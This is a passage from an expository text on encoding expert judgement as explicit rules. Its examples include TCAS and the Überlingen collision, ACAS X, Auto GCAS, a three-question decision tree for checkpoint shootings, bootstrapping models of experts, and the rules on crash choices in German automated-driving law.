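Rule-based programs also tended to fail abruptly when a situation fell outside their rules, a weakness researchers call brittleness. A doctor faced with an unfamiliar disease usually becomes less confident and asks for help, but a program applies whatever rules match, even if the case is unlike anything the rules' author had in mind. Lenat's favourite example was a skin disease program that would diagnose measles if given a description of a rusty old car. Likewise, the hob program will cut the power and sound the alarm if a cook deliberately sets light to brandy in a smoking pan.

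A fallback rule can help when no other rule fits, but it has gaps of its own. In a demonstration later in 1998, TacAir-Soar flew as wingman to a human pilot. According to Nielsen and colleagues, the pilot worded his instructions loosely and the program drifted out of sight. When he gave it a new heading, it asked for a code, because its rules required a coded check for any unfamiliar instruction. It kept flying the wrong way until he supplied the code, and then it came back. The program followed correct procedure, but a human wingman would probably have wondered much sooner why he could no longer see his leader.

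The radio language had the same weakness. The program recognised set phrases, like the brief codes the military teaches its pilots, but Jones and Laird note that no pilot sticks to these codes in real combat. The phrases worked between programs but failed with people.

### Orders to climb and descend

Explicit rules have done much better on airliners. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) receives signals from the radio transponders on nearby aircraft, which report their height, and measures how far away each one is. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left. Two airliners flying straight at each other, each at 450 knots, close a quarter of a nautical mile every second, so they have 35 seconds left when they are 8.75 nautical miles apart. At cruising height, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend, at about that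 point. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units exchange signals so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend.

Large airliners all over the world have to carry the system, and Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, write that it has substantially reduced the risk of mid-air collision. But on 1 July 2002 two aircraft that both had it collided over the German town of Überlingen. One was a Russian Tupolev taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. The other, as FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes, was a Boeing cargo aircraft on its way from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Everyone on board both aircraft died. The last minute went like this:

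| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 seconds | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 seconds | The Swiss air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 38 seconds | The Tupolev starts to descend |
| 36 seconds | TCAS issues an order to climb in the Tupolev and to descend in the Boeing, which descends |
| 0 seconds | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

One of the Tupolev's pilots said, "It says 'climb'." The captain replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller did not know what TCAS had ordered. He had received no answer, so he repeated his instruction 14 seconds after first giving it, and this time the crew acknowledged it, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008).

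The German investigators concluded that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. In terms of the hob program, two rules matched at once, "obey the controller" and "obey TCAS", and the crew had no clear rule for choosing between them. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators heavily criticised the Swiss air traffic service and also found the international regulations on this point ambiguous. The official guide for pilots described TCAS as a "back-up" to controllers, which suggests that the controller comes first.

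Two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided in 2001, before the Überlingen crash. Japanese investigators responded by asking for clearer regulations, but their request came eleven days after Überlingen. In November 2003, as MiGFlug's *Überlingen* recounts, the International Civil Aviation Organization ruled that a TCAS advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction. Advocates of writing more rules expect progress to happen this way, with each failure exposing a missing rule that someone then adds, but this rule came only after 71 people had died.

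### A table that nobody wrote by hand

*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the TCAS logic as hand-crafted over many years, with some rules "whose justification has been lost", a problem familiar from other rule-based programs. Engineers are reluctant to change a rule when nobody remembers what it is for. TCAS also produced many alerts during normal, safe flights, according to the FAA's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (2014).

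Its designers had to deal with noisy sensors, and with pilots and aircraft that respond differently to the same order (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2012). For the successor, ACAS X, engineers modelled how aircraft move and how pilots respond, decided how bad each outcome would be, and had a computer work out the best action in every situation instead of writing the logic by hand.

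The method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 10 for an alert. An airliner is climbing towards the height of another aircraft, and its pilot probably means to level off below that aircraft.

- At 20 seconds, if the airliner has levelled off, there is no danger and the cost is 0. If it is still climbing, an alert leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of collision, so the expected cost is 10 + 10 = 20. Without an alert, the chance is 1 in 10 and the cost is 1,000. The best choice is to alert, at a cost of 20.
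- At 30 seconds, an alert would leave a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision, for a cost of 10 + 1 = 11. Waiting costs 20 multiplied by the chance that the airliner will still be climbing ten seconds later.

If that chance is 5 per cent, waiting loses only 1 point, and the system should stay silent. It should alert at 30 seconds only if the chance is above 55 per cent. A hand-written rule such as "alert whenever the aircraft are 30 seconds apart and converging" would trigger an alarm every time.

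The computer repeats this for every combination of positions and speeds in the model. *Policy Compression* describes the result for ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, as a table that scores the possible manoeuvres in millions of states. Because its sensors are imperfect, the system estimates in flight how likely each state is and averages the scores accordingly. *ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, credits the approach with far fewer nuisance alerts and better safety after billions of hours of simulated flight.

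This is nearly the full table from the earlier arithmetic, except that a computer fills in the rows. Each row is an explicit rule because it specifies checkable conditions and scores for the actions in advance, but no person wrote the rows and there are too many for anyone to sensibly read. People still made the important choices, such as deciding in the invented example that one collision is as bad as 1,000 alerts. Hand-written logic contains such a trade-off too, but it may be scattered over hundreds of rules, which makes it much harder to find and argue about.

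### Pulling up before the ground

TCAS advises a pilot, while the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over the controls of a fighter. It is designed to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, perhaps after passing out in a tight turn or focusing too closely on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

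Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it levelled its wings and pulled up immediately. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to come too close to the ground, it carries out the manoeuvre. A simplified version of the calculation needs only the speed v, the dive angle and the turning acceleration a:

height lost = (v² / a) × (1 − cos(dive angle))

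A fighter flying at 250 metres per second that pulls out of a dive with an acceleration of four times gravity loses about 210 metres of altitude if the dive is at 30 degrees and about 800 metres if it is at 60 degrees. An engineer can calculate these numbers without interviewing a pilot.

Deciding when not to act was at least as important, because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. One requirement published by the US Air Force's Air Combat Command is that the system activate only when necessary. It works without any action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it, as Defence Blog notes.

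Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, says in *Auto GCAS* that it has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a similar figure of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents in the F-16. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and the US Navy is to install it on two of its own aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

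Engineers had a working version of the rule in the mid-1980s, nearly 30 years before the Air Force put it into service. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, ordinary fighters could not use it because computers of the time could not store enough of the data it needed.

### Encoding instinct or replacing it

The collision systems need only a few measurements, mostly of position and speed, which instruments can make fairly accurately. Their designers could also define failure precisely, as a collision. Sullivan had an equally clear aim, which was to avoid killing men on his own side. But his instruments could not measure whose side a man was on, so he had to infer it from what the men did.

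These systems mostly replace a pilot's instinct rather than reproduce it. Auto GCAS is most valuable when the pilot is unconscious and has no judgement to copy. TCAS coordinates the manoeuvres of two aircraft, which good instincts cannot guarantee, because two excellent pilots who see each other at the last moment may both dive. TacAir-Soar was an attempt to encode what pilots know, but it worked best where the simulator had already supplied a description of the situation in the terms its rules required.

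Aviation authorities made the problem easier by changing the aircraft as well as the program. TCAS does not have to recognise a distant speck as an airliner, because the airliner carries a transponder that signals its presence. An army could likewise give its soldiers radio beacons and forbid any launch near one. That rule would have protected the four men on the hilltop even if they had been sitting still, and its author would not have needed to know how the Taliban behave. It would not have protected a goatherd, who has no beacon.

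## Can a few simple rules do as well as a soldier at a checkpoint?

Soldiers at a military checkpoint have to judge from what they can see whether an approaching car contains a family or a bomb. Keller and Katsikopoulos, in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, compared what soldiers did in more than a thousand such encounters with what they would have done if they had followed a rule based on three yes-or-no questions.

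### What NATO told its soldiers

NATO soldiers in Afghanistan carried cards with their rules of engagement, the binding orders on when they could use force. One rule allowed lethal force only in self-defence or against someone they had positively identified as hostile. A soldier who knew this rule could still be unable to tell whether the car in front of him was a threat.

NATO also gave soldiers an "escalation of force" procedure for approaching vehicles, with five steps:

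1. Shout or signal to the driver to stop.
2. Show a weapon and the intention to use it.
3. Fire a warning shot.
4. Fire one shot into the grille or tyres.
5. Destroy the vehicle or eliminate the threat.

Soldiers were to go through the steps gradually "if time and circumstances permit", and could skip or repeat any of them. The procedure listed what they could do, but not when to move up a step or how far to go. According to Keller and Katsikopoulos, NATO developed it for peacekeeping, in which soldiers might have to calm a crowd that was already throwing rocks. It was a way to control people who were plainly hostile, and did not help soldiers judge whether someone was hostile.

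Commanders issued orders to reduce civilian casualties, which seemed to work where senior officers had to approve an attack. Civilian deaths from close air support fell from 359 in 2009 to 187 in 2011. But where individual soldiers had to judge an approaching threat under time pressure, deaths hardly changed, with 36 in 2009, 45 in 2010 and 38 in 2011.

### One cue that fits nearly every case

To find out what the soldiers were responding to, Keller and Katsikopoulos used military reports that WikiLeaks had published. The reports describe vehicles that approached NATO checkpoints, convoys and patrols between January 2004 and December 2009. Two people coded each report, and the researchers dropped 27 that the coders could not agree on. Of the remaining 1,060 reports, seven described suicide attacks. In the other 1,053, nobody in the vehicle was hostile, but the soldiers killed or injured 204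 civilians.

All 1,053 reports mention compliance, meaning that the vehicle slowed down, stopped or moved aside when a soldier signalled. When a vehicle did not comply, the soldiers moved to a higher step in 1,020 cases, repeated a step in 29 and stopped escalating in four. Once a vehicle complied, the soldiers always stopped escalating. The production rule "if the vehicle does not comply, escalate" therefore matches what they did 97 per cent of the time.

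The fit is less impressive than it looks, because soldiers wrote a report only after they had gone beyond shouting. If a driver ignored a shout and the soldier let the car pass, that counted against the rule, but the soldier didn't report it. Nobody knows how many such cases there were. Soldiers who fired on a car also had a reason to mention that the driver had ignored them, since this helped justify the shot.

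The rule also leaves out how far the soldiers escalated. The reports mention soldiers showing a weapon only 349 times, so in at least 704 encounters they apparently went straight from shouting to some kind of shot. Soldiers shot at the vehicle or the people in it in only 196 encounters, but those shots account for 169 of the 204 casualties. They were little or no better than warning shots at making drivers comply.

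Whether a driver complied was a poor guide to danger for the soldiers. All 1,053 of these vehicles failed to comply at some point and were harmless, while the seven attackers all reached their targets. Other attackers may have seen the soldiers and turned back, but the reports do not cover them. Soldiers still have good reason to care about compliance, because a car that slows down gives them more time to think, and those guarding a bomb disposal team cannot let traffic through in any case.

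### A tree with three questions

Keller and Katsikopoulos proposed a fast-and-frugal tree instead. This is a short list of yes-or-no questions, each of which can end the decision:

1. Is there more than one person in the vehicle? If so, treat it as not hostile.
2. If the driver is alone, does the vehicle comply? If not, treat it as hostile.
3. If it complies, is there any other sign of a threat, such as a match with an intelligence report? If so, treat it as hostile, and otherwise as not hostile.

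The questions came from military literature, observation of training, and interviews with instructors and experienced soldiers. All the experts thought the number of people in the vehicle was by far the strongest cue, because insurgents would waste an attacker by putting two in one car. The first question can only clear a vehicle, not identify it as a threat, since many harmless people drive alone.

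In one of the reports, a white Toyota Corolla with two local people in it approached too fast and did not stop when told to. The soldiers had recently heard that a Corolla in the area might be carrying a bomb. They opened fire and wounded both people, one of them a child. A soldier using the tree would have stopped at the first question, before reaching the one about intelligence.

Statistics alone could not have produced a useful rule from the reports. A formula fitted to 1,053 harmless vehicles would predict that no vehicle is ever hostile. Adding the seven attacks would hardly help, because the only cue known for them is that each attacker was alone, so the formula would classify every lone driver as a bomber.

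Simple trees also do fairly well where there is more data. Keller and Katsikopoulos cite a comparison on 30 data sets. When the methods learned from 85 per cent of the cases, the best standard statistical method classified 82 per cent of new cases correctly and the best simple tree 78 per cent. When they learned from only 15 per cent, the scores were 76 and 75 per cent. A complicated method has more numbers to estimate, so it is more likely to treat a chance feature of a small sample as a pattern.

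The experts' knowledge of Afghanistan was limited. *Tying up loose ends* (Keller, Czienskowski and Feufel, 2014), a companion paper, relied on interviews with five German instructors, all of whom had served in Kosovo and none in Afghanistan. Science News' *Decision tree for soldiers could reduce civilian deaths* mentions eight interviewees, with experience of checkpoints in Kosovo or of fighting in Afghanistan. The companion paper's tree also uses the vehicle's speed where the other tree uses compliance. Keller and colleagues say they are illustrating a method, not recommending a particular tree.

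### From 204 casualties to 78

Keller and Katsikopoulos built their tree before they obtained the Afghan reports, so they could use the reports as a fair test of it. They estimated that the tree would have reduced civilian casualties from 204 to 78:

| Type of vehicle | Encounters | Civilians the soldiers killed or injured | Vehicles the tree marks as hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one person | 890 | 183 | 0 |
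| Lone driver, does not comply | 74 | 10 | 74 |
| Lone driver, complies, no other sign of threat | 85 | 8 | 0 |
| Lone driver, complies, other sign of threat | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 1,053 | 204 | 78 |

The last two columns count different things. The 78 is a count of vehicles, and it would equal the number of casualties only if soldiers hit every driver the tree marks as hostile and nobody else, both of which are unlikely. According to Keller and colleagues, even shots meant to kill hurt someone only 72 per cent of the time, so some of the 78 drivers would have escaped injury. But Keller and Katsikopoulos would still let soldiers fire warning shots at vehicles marked as not hostile, and warning shots caused 33 of the original casualties.

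The result also depends on when the soldier asks the second question. All 1,053 vehicles failed to comply at some point, so the 89 lone drivers in the table who "complied" presumably did so only after a further warning. A soldier who judged them by their response to the first signal would have marked them as hostile too, raising the total from 78 to 163.

All of the improvement comes from the first question. If the soldiers had held their fire whenever they saw more than one person and otherwise behaved as they did, there would have been 21 casualties on the same assumptions. The other two questions raise that number to 78, because they mark far more lone drivers as hostile than the soldiers actually hurt. Whether those two questions are worth including depends on how many attackers they would catch.

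### The attacks nobody can check

We cannot answer that from the reports, because the seven that describe attacks record the damage but almost nothing about how the vehicle behaved. All seven attackers were alone, which is encouraging, especially as the researchers learned this only after building the tree. But seven is a small sample. Even if one attack in five involved two people, there would be a 21 per cent chance (0.8^7) that all seven attackers were alone. One missed bomb can kill several soldiers, so a tree that spares many civilians could still be worse overall.

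An enemy could also learn a fixed rule and arrange to pass its first question. Keller and Katsikopoulos recognise this and reply that soldiers could adapt the tree to new data. The new data might well come from a successful attack, much as the rule about obeying TCAS came after the Überlingen collision. But an enemy could also learn the soldiers' existing habit of relaxing when a driver complies. The tree guards against this a little better, because a lone driver who complies still has to pass the third question.

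Nobody had tried the tree in the field. "If this was a drug, it would be time to do a clinical trial," Keller told Science News. A trial would show, among other things, whether soldiers can count the people in a moving car in time to act. Keller and Katsikopoulos suggest that soldiers might need telescopic sights or infrared equipment.

A machine with a good enough camera might be able to answer the first question. The third would be much harder, because "any other sign of a threat" is not a condition a program can check. Keller and colleagues wanted no more than three cues because soldiers may have only a few seconds to decide, so they put everything rare or hard to see into the third question. They concede that this makes the question subjective.

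### Checkpoints in Iraq

When a question is subjective, a soldier's existing beliefs about who is dangerous can influence the answer. *Dangerous feelings* (Gregory, 2019) examined 154 declassified reports of incidents at coalition checkpoints in Iraq, where at one point soldiers were killing or wounding an average of one civilian a day. Soldiers shot one man who was wandering in the road holding a potato, which they mistook for a grenade. They pursued and shot another man who had made a "suspicious U-turn", and killed a three-year-old boy in a taxi that seemed to be going unusually fast. Investigators concluded that soldiers had followed the rules of engagement in 119 of the 154 incidents and broken them in five.

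Soldiers often mentioned bad feelings or gut instincts in their testimony, even when investigators had asked only for the facts, according to Peace Science Digest's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints Even More Dangerous for Civilians in Iraq*. Gregory argues that these feelings drew on assumptions about race and gender that marked "military-age males" as dangerous before they had done anything, and so were not spontaneous. Soldiers were more likely to see such men as a threat if there had been earlier attacks at the checkpoint.

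This fits the laboratory finding that people can treat the same object as stronger evidence for shooting when a Black man holds it. But Gregory's reports cover incidents that officers investigated and leave out the young men whom soldiers waved through, so they cannot show how much being young and male added to the risk.

If Gregory is right, a programmer who fitted rules to these soldiers' decisions would probably end up with "young man" as a sign of danger. Deleting that cue might not be enough. If young men drive alone more often than other people, for example, a program could treat them more harshly by giving too much weight to lone drivers. People can at least read an explicit rule and argue about it, which is difficult with a soldier's bad feeling.

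Gregory doubts that tighter rules of engagement would solve the problem, because soldiers interpret the rules through the same feelings. This is a strong objection to a rule about "hostile intent", since a soldier can see hostile intent in a U-turn, but a weaker one to "hold your fire if there are two people in the car", which leaves much less to interpret.

### Formulas against clinicians

The idea that a crude rule might do better than an experienced person is much older than the checkpoint study. The psychologist Paul Meehl made the case in 1954 in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed 20 studies and concluded that formulas led to better decisions than people did. Grove and Meehl later reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Each study compared people's informal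 judgement with a formula or other fixed procedure, which was almost always at least as accurate. The philosophers Bishop and Trout point out that these studies contain 617 comparisons, and that the person often had more information than the formula and never had less.

Mechanical methods of prediction typically have a modest advantage over human judgement. Grove, Zald and colleagues reviewed studies on health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found that mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest, the two were close or, occasionally, the person did better.

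Researchers normally need the outcomes of many past cases to fit such a formula. For checkpoints, they would need detailed descriptions of many attacks, and NATO's reports contained none.

### A model of the judge

"Bootstrapping" avoids this problem because it requires only a record of the expert's judgements. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, explains the method. The researcher shows an expert a set of cases, preferably more than 100 if they are real ones, and records a prediction for each. A statistical procedure called regression then finds the formula that comes closest to reproducing those predictions:

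predicted judgement = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ

Each X is a cue, such as a patient's age or the number of previous assaults. Each b is the weight the expert seems to give that cue, and a is a constant. The expert does not have to explain anything, so the method can codify a judgement the expert cannot put into words.

A model that copies a person's judgement is usually slightly more accurate than the person. Armstrong found 11 comparisons of forecasts, in which the model was more accurate eight times, less accurate once and tied twice. In a larger review, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) found that the model was more accurate than the judge in 42 of 52 tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results from 259 experimental settings. People's judgements had an average correlation of 0.55 with the truth, where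 1 would be perfect and 0 useless, while the models of those people averaged 0.64.

The model does better because it is consistent. A doctor who sees the same patient's file twice may give two different answers, because she is tired the second time or has just seen a frightening case. These variations have nothing to do with the patient, so they can only make her less accurate on average. The model always gives each piece of information the weight she usually gives it.

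If the judge uses only the listed cues, and simply adds them up, her accuracy is the product of three numbers:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

G measures how well the judge's weights match the ones that would predict best, Rₑ measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues, and Rₛ measures how consistently the judge applies her weights. In Karelaia and Hogarth's review, these averaged 0.81, 0.79 and 0.80, which multiply to 0.51. A model of the judge is perfectly consistent, so Rₛ becomes 1 and the product rises to 0.64.

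The judges' actual average of 0.55 was a little higher than 0.51, at least partly because some of them noticed useful things that were not among the listed cues, or combined the cues in ways that adding them up cannot capture. The full equation has another term for this, which the model leaves out. Bootstrapping therefore stops helping when these insights add more accuracy than the judge's inconsistency takes away.

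That is more likely with experts. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's review, the model raised the correlation by 0.12 for novices but by only 0.03 for experts, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the four tasks where professionals or students predicted violence by psychiatric patients or prisoners, the change ranged from a loss of 0.01 to a gain of 0.06. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that the model had a smaller advantage when judges had to find the cues themselves, as Sullivan did, than when a researcher supplied them.

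The exact weights matter little. Armstrong cites a reanalysis of four studies in which formulas that gave every cue equal weight predicted better than the bootstrapped ones. It matters more to choose the right cues and to know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Bootstrapping doesn't help with either, because it takes both from the expert.

Camerer argues in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* that modelling an expert's judgements improves them slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people can use the method even when they have no record of outcomes. The method is therefore attractive for checkpoints, but without outcomes nobody can tell whether the expert is relying on a meaningless cue. If so, the model will rely on it every time.

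Armstrong gives two examples of such cues. In a 1917 study, experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. A model of their ratings matched the experts closely but had little connection with the actual yield, because the experts had given too much weight to the length of the ear. In a later study, psychiatrists judging which of 40 patients would become violent gave considerable weight to how suspicious a patient seemed, but suspiciousness had almost no correlation with actual assaults.

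The simplest model of the soldiers in Afghanistan is the rule "if the vehicle does not comply, escalate", which fitted 97 per cent of their reported decisions. In the other 33 cases, the soldiers repeated a step or stopped, and nobody in the vehicles was hostile. A machine that always followed the rule would have escalated in those cases too.

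## Can a driver's last-second choice be written as a formula?

Researchers can model how a person makes choices using only a record of those choices, even if each one takes a second and nobody could explain it afterwards. A group at Osnabrück University in Germany tried this with drivers who cannot avoid a crash and can only choose what to hit.

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, used a headset to put 105 people in the driver's seat of a car on a suburban road. Obstacles came out of fog in both lanes, or sometimes in only one. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups. Drivers could not brake, but they could change lanes with the arrow keys until the car was about 15 metres away. The researchers varied the car's speed and the distance to the fog to give drivers either four seconds or one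 second to choose. Each person made nine choices under each time limit.

### One value for each obstacle

The main model gives each obstacle a single number, its value, and predicts a choice from the difference between two values:

chance of sparing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B)))

Here V_A and V_B are the values of the two obstacles. A computer found the set of values that best fitted the drivers' choices. In the four-second trials, the boy had a value of 2.76 and the man 2.12. The difference is 0.64, so the model predicts that drivers will spare the boy 65.5 per cent of the time. A difference of 3 would raise this to 95 per cent. Two more numbers in the formula account for a preference for the left or right lane and a reluctance to leave the starting lane.

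Sütfeld and colleagues compared this model with two others. One had a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs of obstacles. The other had one value for each of five categories: an empty lane, objects, animals, people and groups. The researchers fitted each model to nine-tenths of the choices, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every choice.

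| Model | Numbers to estimate | Correct with 4 seconds | Correct with 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number for each pair | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| One value for each obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| One value for each category | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

The model with a number for each pair can represent inconsistent preferences. In the four-second trials, it ranked the goat above the boar and the boar above the deer, but the deer above the goat. Each pair had only about six trials, so this inconsistency was probably due to chance, and the extra numbers made the model's predictions slightly worse.

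A single scale of value therefore predicted these drivers' choices well. The figure of 91.6 per cent is slightly high, because Sütfeld and colleagues excluded three people who had contradicted the model's prediction in more than half of their trials.

### Most of the choices were easy

The five-category model treats a boy, a man and a woman as equal, yet it was almost as accurate as the model that gave each of them a separate value. Most of the accuracy must therefore have come from pairs such as a person and an object, where nearly everyone agrees. A programmer could have written the rule for such pairs, "people before animals, animals before objects", without an experiment.

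The close choices are harder to predict. The values imply that drivers choosing between the man and the woman would hit the man 42 per cent of the time. In the four-second trials, the two appeared together five times, and drivers hit the man in four of them. Five trials are too few to show a real preference or to show that the model works for such choices.

Later experiments tested more choices between people. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) found in *How does the method change what we measure?* that drivers spared children in about 90 per cent of cases, women in about 60 per cent and elderly people in about 10 per cent. Age therefore mattered a great deal, and the model with five categories had probably done so well in 2017 because few trials had a person in each lane. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2019) also varied the number of people in *Human Decisions in Moral Dilemmas are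 Largely Described by Utilitarianism*, and found that drivers generally spared the larger group.

These experiments also simplify a real crash, because the driver knows exactly what the car will hit and which lanes are open, and has no brakes. A formula for choosing between two labelled obstacles would be little help to a car that could not tell a child from a bollard. The distance rules in Arkin's governor similarly depended on other software to tell friend from enemy.

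### What haste changes

Drivers were much less predictable when they had one second to choose. This could mean that people value different things when they act on instinct than when they deliberate, or just that they make more mistakes when they hurry.

The trials with an empty lane help to separate these explanations, because a driver who hits the only obstacle in the road has almost certainly pressed the wrong key. Drivers did this in 2.8 per cent of such trials with four seconds and 12.0 per cent with one second. If drivers had the same values under both time limits and a slip simply reversed a choice, the rise in slips would lower the model's accuracy from 91.6 to about 83.5 per cent, which is most of the observed fall to 80.8. A slip rate of 15 per cent with one second would account for the whole fall, and about a hundred empty-lane trials under each limit are too few to distinguish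 12 per cent from 15.

Other results also look like the effect of random errors. The range of values was half as wide in the one-second trials as in the four-second trials, which fits because random errors make every choice look more like a coin toss. Drivers were slightly reluctant to change lanes only when they had four seconds. If they had simply been too slow to react in the one-second trials, they would have stayed in their starting lane more often. This difference in reluctance is the best sign that haste changed something besides the error rate, but it affected only choices between obstacles of similar value.

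The 2019 study compared more time limits. Choices did not clearly differ between a four-second limit in virtual reality and unlimited time at a desktop screen, where people made most of their choices within about four seconds anyway. Limits of 1.2 and 1.6 seconds weakened the preference for younger people. Sütfeld and colleagues could not tell whether this was because drivers pressed the wrong key or misjudged someone's age, or because they ran out of time to weigh one person against another. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a newer study of traffic dilemmas, warns that answers to written dilemmas can depend on the wording, but drivers in the 2019 study made broadly similar choices whether they read about the obstacles or saw them.

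The formula is therefore most accurate when people have time to deliberate briefly. Even a second is longer than drivers usually get in a real emergency of this kind, as Sütfeld and colleagues point out, so the formula fits worst in the trials closest to instinct. They see this as an argument for letting a machine decide when time is very short.

### Why copy the drivers at all?

Keeling (2017), in a commentary on *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, objected that how people behave in a collision does not show how a car ought to behave, and added that people cannot think clearly under such pressure. The engineers who program a car do not face that pressure, so we can reasonably expect them to do better than a driver's snap judgement. Keeling would start from one of the best available moral theories, such as utilitarianism, which favours whatever produces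 the least overall harm.

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) replied in *Response* that drivers with four seconds had agreed too closely for their critical thinking to have broken down. They also denied wanting cars to copy people unreflectively. Engineers can see each value in the formula, so they can change or remove one to satisfy a law or a moral principle. Moral theories conflict and leave gaps. Utilitarianism might direct a car towards a cyclist wearing a helmet, because she is more likely to survive, and it does not explain how to measure the harm each option would cause.

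The point about agreement is weak, because people can share a bias, as the students in the shooting task did. The reply about visible values is better, because an engineer can look up and correct the value a formula gives to a stranger's life, which nobody can do with a driver. But once engineers correct the values on moral grounds, they have to defend those grounds without relying on the drivers' choices.

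### The German commission

In 2016 the German transport minister asked a group of experts for ethical guidelines on automated driving. The group's 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. They published their findings in June 2017, a month before the Osnabrück study, as the *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving Report*.

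The commission held that a genuine dilemma, such as a choice between two lives, depends on the specific situation and on how the people in it behave. Programmers therefore cannot standardise such decisions or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". A court can excuse a driver's choice afterwards because it knows the circumstances, but the commission did not think anyone could readily turn such verdicts into general rules beforehand.

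The commission also had an objection that applies even if the programmed decision is correct. Suppose a car comes round a bend on a hillside and children are playing in the road. A human driver can steer over the cliff or risk killing the children. In an automated car, the programmer has already decided whether the person inside will die. The commission thought that leaving this decision to somebody else was hard to reconcile with treating people as free to make their own moral choices.

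Despite these doubts, the commission adopted some rules, including one that a car must accept damage to property or animals if this will prevent injury to people. The commission admitted that this rule could go wrong, for example if the property is a road tanker that spills its oil or equipment whose loss cuts off a city's electricity. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases. Edwards had accepted a similar compromise when he set his minimum cloud ceiling.

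Another rule forbids any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental condition, so a formula could not give a boy 2.76 and a man 2.12. The commission found it harder to decide whether the number of people should count. It thought programming cars in general to injure as few people as possible might be justifiable if this lowered everyone's risk equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will suffer a rare side effect. But it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not agree on cases where several people are already in immediate danger.

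### What the law adopted

Germany passed a law on autonomous driving in 2021. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, sets out its requirements for a car's accident-avoidance system:

- The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm is unavoidable, it must give the protection of human life the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

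The current text, which Germany's justice ministry publishes online, still contains all three. According to Kirchmair, the law neither forbids cars to count lives nor requires them to save the larger number. It therefore doesn't specify what a car should do if it is heading towards three people and could swerve into one. A 2022 decree added that a car must not put its occupants' lives ahead of other people's. This was a response to a Mercedes representative who had said that the company's cars would protect their owners first.

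The law thus requires cars to put people before animals and objects, the part of the drivers' judgement that was easy to predict, and forbids the preference for the young that appeared strongly in 2019. Kirchmair thinks the law leaves too much open to be a model for other countries, partly because surveys show that most people want cars to save the larger number.

The law is more specific about who is in charge. Every autonomous car must have a human "technical supervisor" who can switch it off or enable a manoeuvre from outside, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021). If the supervisor prescribes a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must not carry it out and must put itself into a state of minimal risk. The crew over Überlingen had no such clear rule about whether to follow the controller or the machine.

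### A careful driver as a set of delays

The German commission's first answer was that engineers should design cars so that dilemmas do not arise. To do this, regulators and developers need to know what a good driver could have avoided, and they have written several formulas to model such a driver.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. Its guidance includes a model of a "competent and careful" human driver, which separates collisions that a system ought to prevent from those that nobody could fairly expect it to prevent. When a car from the next lane cuts in, the modelled driver reacts in four steps:

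1. The driver notices the other car once it has strayed more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking begins.
4. The braking takes 0.6 seconds to reach full strength, about three-quarters of the acceleration due to gravity.

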